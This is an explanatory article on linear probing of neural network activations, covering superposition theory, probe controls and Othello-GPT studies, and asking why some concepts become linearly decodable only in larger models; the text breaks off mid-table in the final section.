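# Concepts that become linearly decodable only above a certain model size

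## What it means for a concept to be linearly decodable, and for that to begin at a certain size

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It processes the text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes as input and adds to. In a mid-sized model, an activation has a few thousand entries, and a single entry seldom means anything by itself.

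A concept is linearly decodable when we can predict it by checking whether a sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a fixed weight, passes a threshold. The predictions must be clearly better than some baseline on examples not used to choose the weights. The concept can be anything an experimenter can label, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement.

Some studies report that linear decoding works for the larger models in a series and fails for the smaller ones. The best-known claim of this kind is in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which concluded that language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly "at sufficient scale". This matters to people who build monitors because experiments on small models take less compute, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using small models to steer large ones. A method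 developed on a small model may not work if the concept isn't linearly decodable there.

### Probes, directions and steering

The tool for checking is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted separate classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks, leaving the networks themselves untouched, and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. For a yes-or-no concept the probe is

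p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where x is the activation, w holds one weight per entry, w·x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1, so p serves as the probability of "yes". The vector w is a direction in activation space. Moving x along w raises p, and moving x at right angles to w leaves p where it was.

Logistic regression, the usual way of finding w, adjusts the weights to make the known labels as probable as possible. The difference in means needs no such fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, so w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark explain this by features whose directions are not at right angles, as in the following example with a two-number activation. Suppose truth is t = +1 or −1, topic is some number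 c unrelated to truth, and the network stores x = (t + c, c). Logistic regression settles on the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the topic and leaves t exactly. The difference in means is (2, 0), because topic averages out. If we want to turn a false statement into a true one, adding (2, 0) changes t from −1 to +1 and leaves c alone. Adding (1, −1) also changes t to +1 but lowers c by one, so the direction that is better for reading truth is worse for changing it. Such overlaps may be common if networks store more features than a layer has dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

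Steering means adding a vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. The activation x becomes x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength, and the network computes its remaining layers from the altered value.

Studies often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but gives the negatives higher scores. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

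### Absent, tangled or decodable

When a linear probe fails, the concept may be missing from the activation, or the activation may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. The standard example of the second case is exclusive-or, a label that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| First input (r) | Second input (s) | Label | Product (r × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
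| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four points form a square when plotted by r and s, with the two points labelled 1 at opposite corners. No line separates these two points from the other two. If a probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b could separate them, the points labelled 1 would require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The points labelled 0 would require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum.

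The label is "tangled" in the sense that r and s fully determine it and a nonlinear classifier finds it easily, but a linear probe on r and s cannot separate the two groups. If the network also writes the product rs into a third coordinate, a linear probe succeeds, because r + s − 2rs equals the label at every point and the plane r + s − 2rs = ½ therefore separates the groups. If the layer kept only r, the label would be absent, since each value of r goes with both labels equally often and no classifier could beat guessing.

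Real networks do something like adding the third coordinate as data pass through them. Alain and Bengio point out that later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The information was present from the start, and the network changed it into a form that a linear probe could use.

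Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if an activation preserves its input, a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from it. A classifier that had learned geography, for example, could label statements about cities from almost any layer of almost any model. So a concept is probably missing from a language model less often than failed probes suggest. When a linear probe fails on a small model, it shows only that no weighted sum of the activations worked. Showing that the concept is present but tangled takes a further experiment, in which a nonlinear classifier succeeds on the same held-out examples. Even then, the classifier may have computed part of the concept itself.

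### Reading, transfer and intervention

Experimenters test a direction in at least three ways. In the reading test, they check whether the probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on. In the transfer test, they check whether the same direction works, without retraining, on examples with different wording or a different theme. In the intervention test, they change the activation along the direction and check whether the model's output changes as expected for that concept.

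In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinctions, which they call weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability, and one of their probes passes only the easiest test. They studied a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The concept was task progress, the fraction of the job still to do. A linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. When they changed the object named in the instruction from a pear to an apple, the probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably been relying on the images alone. A probe retrained with swapped instructions did respond to them, but its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. Pushing activations along the original probe's direction did not move the robot's actions towards those of a later stage of the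 task. The probe still detected stalled robots about as well as established methods. Monitoring requires a probe to pass the reading and transfer tests, while the intervention test is necessary only for steering.

Text data can mislead a probe in a similar way. True statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" are also more probable as text than false ones, but inserting "not" reverses this, making false statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France" the more probable ones. A probe that detected plausibility instead of truth would pass a test for truth on the plain sentences but could do worse than chance on the negated ones.

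Passing the transfer test does not guarantee passing the intervention test either. Marks and Tegmark scored interventions on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they found directions using statements about cities and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77, even though the two kinds of probe classified the translations with very similar accuracy. For the reverse intervention, which aimed to make the model label true statements "false", the scores were 0.19 and 0.90.

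A direction can also classify a concept poorly but succeed in an intervention. A difference-in-means direction found on text that was merely likely or unlikely was a poor truth classifier overall, yet scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation statements. If they are right, an intervention can succeed by acting on a property that is correlated with the concept, so interventions also need test examples in which the two differ.

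### Why a readable concept may go unused

Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* why a probe may decode information that the network doesn't use. The experimenter fits the probe after the network has learned its task, and nothing in this procedure connects the probe's weights to what the network's later layers do with the activation.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A small nonlinear probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from ready-made word vectors. With random initial word vectors instead, accuracy for that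 type of network dropped to about 61%, still above chance.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found the same gap inside a single truth probe. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model, into many smaller features. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing as many random features flipped 1%. The model may therefore use only part of a probe's direction, and the researchers could not tell which part from the weights alone.

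*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) suggests why information that probes can decode may have little effect on a network's output. In networks that count objects in images, probes decoded the count accurately from final-layer activations at the objects' positions. Replacing those activations had little effect, apparently because the network no longer passed information on from there. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at these positions could flip the answer, even though probes found only traces of the count.

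A failed intervention can also mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered a truth label perfectly, but adding the probe's direction to the activations in one of the models produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of four strengths. The largest addition was under 9% of the activation's typical length, so a larger one might have had more effect.

### Controls

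The first requirement for showing that a concept is linearly decodable is to test the probe on held-out data, and this matters more as models grow. A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries can fit any labelling of almost any set of up to 4,097 examples, so a high score on those training examples is not evidence that the concept is decodable. This limit rises with the model's width, which makes it easier for a probe to fit its training data regardless of the concept.

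The next control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that the untrained layers of a small digit-recognition network cut a probe's test error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang probed the second layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech and got 96.6% accuracy. An untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 96.3%. A comparison across model sizes needs this control at every size, since a wider random network also gives the probe more features to use.

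Training a probe on shuffled labels shows what it can score when there is nothing to find. Hewitt and Liang made the test stricter by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that a probe could do well by memorising words. They call the real score minus this control score selectivity. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags; a nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The nonlinear probe's 0.1-point advantage on real parts of speech means little when it can memorise so much more, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Belinkov notes that it is less clear what the random labels should attach to when the inputs are whole sentences. One answer, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), is to shuffle labels only among activations from the same position in a chain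 of reasoning, so that position cannot explain the score.

None of this rules out that a probe could succeed from the wording of the text alone. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore computes a floor, the score that a classifier reaches from fragments of words and phrases without a language model, and reports how much of the distance from floor to ceiling the probe covers. For Marks and Tegmark's statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the floor was 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score on them shows almost nothing. When the floor classifier was trained on number statements and tested on translations, its score fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97, or (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 94% of the distance.

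### What an onset claim has to specify

An onset is the model size at which a concept first passes a stated test within a model family. A model family is a set of models of several sizes, built and trained in much the same way. The onset depends on the test, so the same concept can have an early onset for reading, a later one for transfer, and none for intervention.

The baseline and the pass mark matter as much. Suppose five models of increasing size gave AUROCs of 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.86. The concept would first count as decodable in the third model with a pass mark of 0.7, and in the fourth with a pass mark of 0.8, even though the scores climb steadily. If a baseline classifier already scored 0.8, the fourth model's 0.81 would be almost no improvement.

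Researchers also have to name the layer, because a concept can be easy to decode in the middle of a network and hard to decode near its start. Larger models usually have more layers, so reporting each model's best layer gives the larger one more chances of a lucky score, unless researchers choose the layer on separate data. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the test dataset.

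Comparing models within one family is meant to hold factors other than size constant. Belinkov warns that the networks being compared were often trained on different data, which makes it hard to attribute a difference between them to their design. The same problem applies to size. If a concept is linearly decodable in one company's 70-billion-parameter model but not in another company's 7-billion-parameter model, the cause could be the size, the training text, the length of training or the later tuning for chat, and the probe results alone can't show which.

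## Theory: why a concept might get its own direction only in a larger network

A small network may fail to give a concept a readable direction because its activations have too few dimensions. The properties of text that help predict the next token probably far outnumber the entries in an activation. Through superposition, a network can still represent many of them along overlapping directions, but the overlap causes interference, so the presence of one property slightly shifts the readings for others. A wider activation has room for more directions with smaller overlaps, which gives some reason to expect concepts to become easier to read as networks grow. It is less clear how sudden the change should be, or whether lack of room is the right explanation for a concept such as truth.

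### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network small enough to analyse by hand. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for a feature, meaning some property that an input can have. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is called the sparsity. At S = 0.99, a feature is active in one input out of a hundred. The network compresses the n numbers into d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and then reconstructs the input:

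h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h plays the part of the activation and d is the width. The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the compressed space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads every feature with a weighted sum along its own direction. The network then adds a constant b to each reading, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

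L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. In a language model, the importance of a feature would correspond to how much it improves the prediction of text.

If we leave out the ReLU, training in effect reduces a simpler quantity:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1, and the right-hand sum grows when directions overlap. In this version, storing more than d features never lowers the total. The ReLU changes that, because a slightly negative b pushes small false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Sparsity also helps, since rarely active features seldom interfere with each other.

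After training, the network has either dropped a feature, stored it in superposition, or given it its own dimension. The smallest case that shows all three outcomes has two features and a single number h to store them in. The network can drop one feature and use h only for the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that one raises h and the other lowers it. The second option gives perfect reconstruction when only one feature is active, but the two partly cancel when both are.

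Suppose each feature is active in a fraction p of inputs. Dropping a feature of importance I adds I(p/3 − p²/4) to the expected loss, because the network can do no better than output the feature's average value every time. Representing two features in opposite directions adds (I₁ + I₂)p²/6, because errors occur only in the fraction p² of inputs where both are active. For p = 0.3 and a first feature of importance 1, the expected losses are as follows.

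| Importance of second feature | Drop the second | Opposite directions | Drop the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.008** | 0.017 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.078 | **0.030** | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.775 | 0.165 | **0.078** |

The lowest loss in each row is in bold. As the second feature becomes more important, it goes from being dropped to sharing the dimension at an importance of about 0.24, and then to having the dimension alone at about 4.2. The loss changes smoothly at these points, but the best W jumps from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity and found similarly sharp boundaries.

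Sparsity moves the boundaries because p² shrinks faster than p. If each feature is active in only 5% of inputs, sharing is better than dropping the second feature as long as that feature's importance is above about 0.027. Sparsity has the same effect with five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the trained network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

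### Adding width

Extra width lets the network store features it would otherwise drop. With a second dimension, the two features in the table would each get their own dimension, and the loss would be zero. Elhage and colleagues found that when there are many equally important features, doubling the network's width doubles the number of features it learns.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network at many widths, using 10,000 features of equal importance and equal frequency, of which 50 were active in an average input. In narrow networks the features split into two groups. Some had directions of normal length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished one group from the other. In wider networks more features had a proper direction, until at a critical width all of them did. Guo and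 colleagues explain this by comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, whereas the interference from storing it shrinks as the network gets wider. The costs balance at a width of roughly

d* ≈ E ln(n/E)

times a constant of order one, where E is the average number of active features. For their settings the expression comes to 50 × ln(200), or about 265.

When some features were more frequent than others, the network stored the frequent ones first and the rare ones last. If language models behave the same way, rare concepts should have later onsets than common ones. The share of features with a direction rose continuously with width, but at any given width nearly every feature was either present at normal length or almost absent. A survey of thousands of concepts could therefore find a steady rise in the share that a probe can decode, even if each concept appeared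 over a narrow range of widths.

A narrow network can also merge features. If two features tend to occur together and there is room for only one direction, the toy model stores their sum and discards their difference. Elhage and colleagues tested this with three pairs of features in two dimensions, where the two features in each pair were always active together. All three pairs merged when the features were active in roughly 25% to 50% of inputs, and none merged when they were active in 5% or less. A small model could similarly merge truth and plausibility into one direction. A probe would then fail on negated statements, but a probe on a larger model with two separate directions could succeed.

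### Interference and the width of the activation

A feature in superposition is still a direction. The activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, so it moves along Wᵢ as feature i gets stronger, however many other features share the space. In the exclusive-or example, by contrast, no direction tracks the label. Superposition alone therefore doesn't usually make a concept tangled, but it does add noise when the concept is read from the activation.

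To see how much noise to expect, suppose that every feature has a random direction of length 1 in a space of width d, and that an active feature has the value 1. We read one feature along its own direction while k = 100 others are active. The reading is

w·h = z + (w·w₁ + w·w₂ + … + w·w₁₀₀)

where z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Each overlap w·wⱼ averages zero and has a variance of 1/d. The hundred overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to k/d, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(k/d). If we call the feature present whenever the reading is above 0.5, we make an error whenever the noise exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction. Treating the noise as a bell curve gives these error rates.

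| Width d | Standard deviation of noise | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 512 | 0.44 | 13% |
| 1,024 | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| 2,048 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.07% |

The formula changes gradually with width, but the result can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a monitor looks for a concept present in one text out of a thousand. At a width of 512, it would raise about 129 false alarms per thousand texts and have an 87% chance of catching the real case. At 4,096, it would raise fewer than one false alarm per thousand texts and almost always catch the real case. Someone who tried only these two widths could easily conclude that only the larger network has the concept.

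However, noise of this size can't explain a probe that does little better than guessing, unless the feature is weak. For most features the AUROC is about 0.95 even at a width of 512, and it would fall to 0.6 only at a width of around 13. But if a feature moves the activation only a fifth as far as the others do, the AUROC is 0.63 at a width of 512 and 0.82 at 4,096. Many researchers would report that increase as an onset.

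Packing the directions better wouldn't reduce interference much. When features far outnumber dimensions, random directions already have an average squared overlap of 1/d, and no arrangement can get appreciably below that. Some features can still have less interference than others. Guo and colleagues found that frequent features got more room and had less interference, so a rare concept may be noisier than the table suggests.

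The assumption that k stays at 100 for every width is more doubtful. In the toy model, a network below the critical width uses extra dimensions to store more features, so more stored features are active at once. Guo and colleagues found that the number of stored features per dimension peaked around the critical width. By their noise formula, readings of the features already stored would get no less noisy until the network reached that width. So below the critical width, a concept would become readable when the network starts to store it, probably over a narrow range of widths, while above it every concept already has a direction and the readings improve gradually.

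### What a trained probe can and cannot correct

In the example, each feature is read along its own direction, but a trained probe can use a different direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy" features whose directions overlap. If the probe for "cat" is at right angles to the direction of "happy", it reads "cat" correctly whether or not "happy" is active. The logistic regression probe in the truth-and-topic example did the same by subtracting the topic.

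This works best when the interference comes from a limited set of features. Suppose all the texts in an experiment involve the same 200 other features and the width is 512. A probe direction can then be at right angles to all 200, and with enough training examples such a probe would make no errors, whereas the feature's own direction has an error rate of 13%. But on texts that involve 100 unfamiliar features, the probe's error rate is about 19%, because the correction has made it more sensitive to everything else. Such a probe passes the reading test but does badly on the transfer test. A wider network narrows the gap, because removing 200 directions matters less when there are 4,096 dimensions. If the active features vary freely across a pool much larger than d, the noise is about equally strong in every direction, so the probe can correct little of it.

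Garg and colleagues also show that features stored linearly cannot always be read linearly. Suppose an activation stores m features, any k of which may be active. To recover every feature accurately, a nonlinear decoder needs a width of about k log(m/k), while a linear probe needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k). Adding a threshold to the probe barely changes this. At some widths in between, a nonlinear decoder always succeeds, but linear probes must fail on some inputs because the features are in superposition.

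These inputs have unlucky combinations of features whose overlaps all add in the same direction, and ordinary text may rarely contain them. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) compare the worst case with the typical one in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They read each feature along its own direction and apply a threshold, as in the example above. If the active features are random, this method recovers all of them with high probability as long as their number is at most of the order of d/log n. A guarantee for every combination holds only up to about √d. With 100,000 features and the constants ignored, these limits are about 44 and 23 at a width of 512, and about 356 and 64 at a width of 4,096. A hundred active features would exceed both limits in the narrower network but only the worst-case limit in the wider one. A probe on the wider network could therefore score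 almost perfectly on a random test set and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail.

### Measurements in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to explain why larger language models have lower loss. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training term that either shrinks the weights or keeps them from shrinking. With weak superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, and most of the loss came from the features it left out. With strong superposition, it stored all of them, and the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. A concept can therefore be missing from a small model and present in a large one under weak superposition, whereas under strong superposition both models have it and it can be read more cleanly from the larger one.

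They then looked for signs of strong superposition in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix, which turns an activation into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d to the power −0.91 (±0.04), close to the −1 that the toy model predicts.

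These results fit strong superposition, but random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/d. The results provide little evidence about concepts such as truth, because tokens are probably the features a language model is least likely to drop, since it has to be able to output every token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that the measurements support an interpretation of the head and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues left the transformer layers out of their toy model and expect depth to contribute to the loss too. Depth increases with width in the families they examined, so an exponent fitted to width may partly reflect depth.

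A more direct test is to make a network narrower and see which concepts it still represents. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) did this with Pythia-410M, a model of width 1,024. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active features, and found 28,665 features in a middle layer, with about 218 active at a time. That is more than twice the 100 active features in the example above, though such counts depend on how the autoencoder is trained. With these numbers, the formula for the critical width gives 218 × ln(28,665/218), or about 1,065, slightly more than the model's actual width.

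Sarkar and Deka then trained narrower copies with the same 24 layers to imitate the original's predictions. By their formula, a copy of width 128 has room for only 3,446 of the features and loses the other 88%. Its predictions were clearly worse than those of a copy at full width. Yet linear probes for six concepts worked almost as well as on the original model:

| Concept | Original, width 1,024 | Copy, width 128 |
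|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Is in French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Is about sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Is a legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Is a medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

All of these concepts thus remained readable after an eightfold cut in width. Sarkar and Deka suggest that hundreds of fine-grained features support each broad concept, and that enough of them survive. However, the test was easy. The probes used activations averaged over a whole passage, which evens out much of the noise, and a classifier that only counted words would probably recognise French or legal text too. The 88% is also a prediction from the formula, since they did not count the features in the narrow copies. The experiment is good evidence that narrow networks do not lose every kind of concept, but it does not show what happens to rarer or more abstract ones.

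### Features that the network has to compute

The toy model receives its features as input and only has to preserve them, whereas a language model has to compute features such as the truth of a statement from tokens. To represent the truth of "The city of Paris is in France", the network must work out which city the name refers to, recall the country it is in, and compare that country with the one in the sentence. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so these steps need several layers. Elhage and colleagues show that a small network can compute simple functions, such as absolute values, on features in superposition, but these are much simpler than recalling facts and comparing them.

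A small network may therefore lack a truth direction because it never compares the city's country with the country in the sentence. Its activation could contain both countries, each in a clear direction, but have no direction for whether they match, as in the exclusive-or example before the network adds the product. Extra width would reduce the noise in both readings but wouldn't by itself add the comparison, although a wider layer might do without it by memorising common pairs of cities and countries. More layers would give the network a chance to do the comparison.

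A feature's importance also matters, because training favours features to the extent that they improve predictions. Representing truth may improve predictions only slightly once a network tracks which words usually go together. A network could therefore have enough room and layers for a truth direction without developing one.

Experiments on a small model can help distinguish these explanations. If interference is the problem, a linear probe should score somewhat above its baseline, and averaging activations over several tokens that carry the concept should improve its score. If the network never computes the concept, a linear probe should fail, but a nonlinear classifier may succeed. If the network has also discarded the information needed to compute the concept, both should fail.

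Comparing models of different sizes within an ordinary family is less informative, because the larger models usually have both wider activations and more layers. Separating the effects of width and depth requires networks that differ in only one of them. Sarkar and Deka's narrow copies differ only in width, but the six concepts they tested need little computation. Probing similar copies for the truth of statements would show more directly whether width matters for truth, and varying the number of layers at a fixed width would do the same for depth.

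## Small networks trained on board games

Networks trained on lists of moves from board games are small enough that researchers can train several with different depths but the same width. Games also provide exact labels for probes, since the moves so far determine what is on every square.

### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs, black for one side and white for the other, on an 8-by-8 board. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A disc can change colour several times, so knowing who placed it is not enough to tell its current colour.

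Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves before it. The network has eight layers, a width of 512 and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its input doesn't include the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 human games.

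The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues retrained the network without the games that began with one particular opening move, which make up about a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. In the best layer, a linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7%, against 25.4% on an untrained network. An untrained network also passes on information about the moves, so the nonlinear probe's high error there makes it unlikely that the probe was itself computing the board from the moves.

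The network also used the board representation that the nonlinear probe had found. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at five successive layers until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. The board seemed to be a clear case of a tangled concept, and Li and colleagues called its representation "nonlinear in an essential way".

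### Ownership instead of colour

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer. With the original labels, their linear probe reached 75.0% and a nonlinear probe reached 98.7%.

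The new labels work because colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" with Black to move or "yours" with White to move, and white otherwise. Suppose that a disc on a given square shifts the activation by v if it is "mine" and by −v if it is "yours". Black discs are then at +v and white discs at −v when Black is to move, and the reverse when White is. A linear probe for "black" has to use one direction for all positions, and any direction will be wrong about half the time. Information about whose turn it is doesn't help, because in a linear probe it can only raise or lower all the readings together, not reverse them. A nonlinear probe can reverse them, which explains why it succeeded with the original labels.

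The linear black/white probe's 75% accuracy fits this explanation. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and about 47% of squares are empty, averaged over a full game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be correct on about 47% + 53%/2, or roughly 73%, of squares. The linear probe may therefore have learned little except which squares were empty.

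Predicting legal moves doesn't require colours. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that stores ownership can apply the same weights on every turn. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Nanda and colleagues found some that took information only from every second move, and therefore from only one player's moves.

The ownership directions also pass the intervention test. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations at each layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average to 0.02.

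Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Whether a concept counts as linearly decodable depends on the label a researcher chooses, and a poor choice could also make it falsely appear that only larger models represent the board linearly. If a larger Othello network happened to compute colours as well as ownership, a linear black/white probe would fail on the small network and succeed on the large one, even though both represented the board linearly.

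If a second variable, such as whose turn it is, might be reversing the label, we can check by training a separate probe for each value of that variable. In positions with Black to move, "mine" and "black" are the same label, so a linear black/white probe works as well as an ownership probe. A black/white probe trained on positions with White to move also works, but its direction is reversed. Finding two good probes with opposite directions would suggest that the concept was linear all along.

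### How much the moves give away

Even a high probe score may reflect facts that are easy to get from the list of moves. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* checks for this as it does with the truth probes, by measuring how much of the distance from floor to ceiling a probe recovers. Garg calls this distance the headroom. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained classifiers on three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves that all ignored flips. The most detailed recorded who had placed each disc and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc. The table shows how much of the headroom linear probes on Othello-GPT recovered.

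| Information available to the floor classifier | Floor, black/white | Share recovered | Floor, mine/yours | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

The black/white probe had an accuracy of 0.745, which is higher than the 0.46 that comes from always guessing "empty" but lower than the score from disc placement alone. The mine/yours probe reached 0.986, and most of its lead over the placement score must come from information about flips. Garg also gave a linear classifier both the placement summary and the network's activations. Including the activations raised its accuracy by 0.18 with mine/yours labels but did not improve it with black/white labels.

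The result depends on which summaries the floor classifier may use. A classifier given a rough guess at the flips would leave less room for improvement. The number of labelled examples matters too. Garg trained probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies used, and the nonlinear black/white probe reached only 0.89 instead of about 0.98, while the linear mine/yours probe scored almost as high as before. Too few labels can make a concept look less decodable, especially when the probe has to learn an exclusive-or.

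Floors can also change how we interpret a difference between model sizes. Garg rechecked linear probes that Gurnee and Tegmark had trained to predict the coordinates of places in New York City from Llama 2 activations. The R² was 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names scored 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), so the larger model's higher score doesn't show that it has begun to form a map of the city. Names often contain boroughs or numbers, and the larger model may just preserve these clues better. For places around the world, the spelling floor was 0.61 and the two models scored 0.88 and 0.91, so both clearly encode more about location than the spelling provides.

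### Networks with one to eight layers

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer, all on more than 20 million random games. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and the others 98.6% to 99.9% of the time.

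They trained linear probes on each of the network's eight layers, using both kinds of label. The last column of the table gives the mine/yours accuracy as the average number of squares, out of 64, that the probe misclassified.

| Layer | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty | Wrong squares, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 5.9 |
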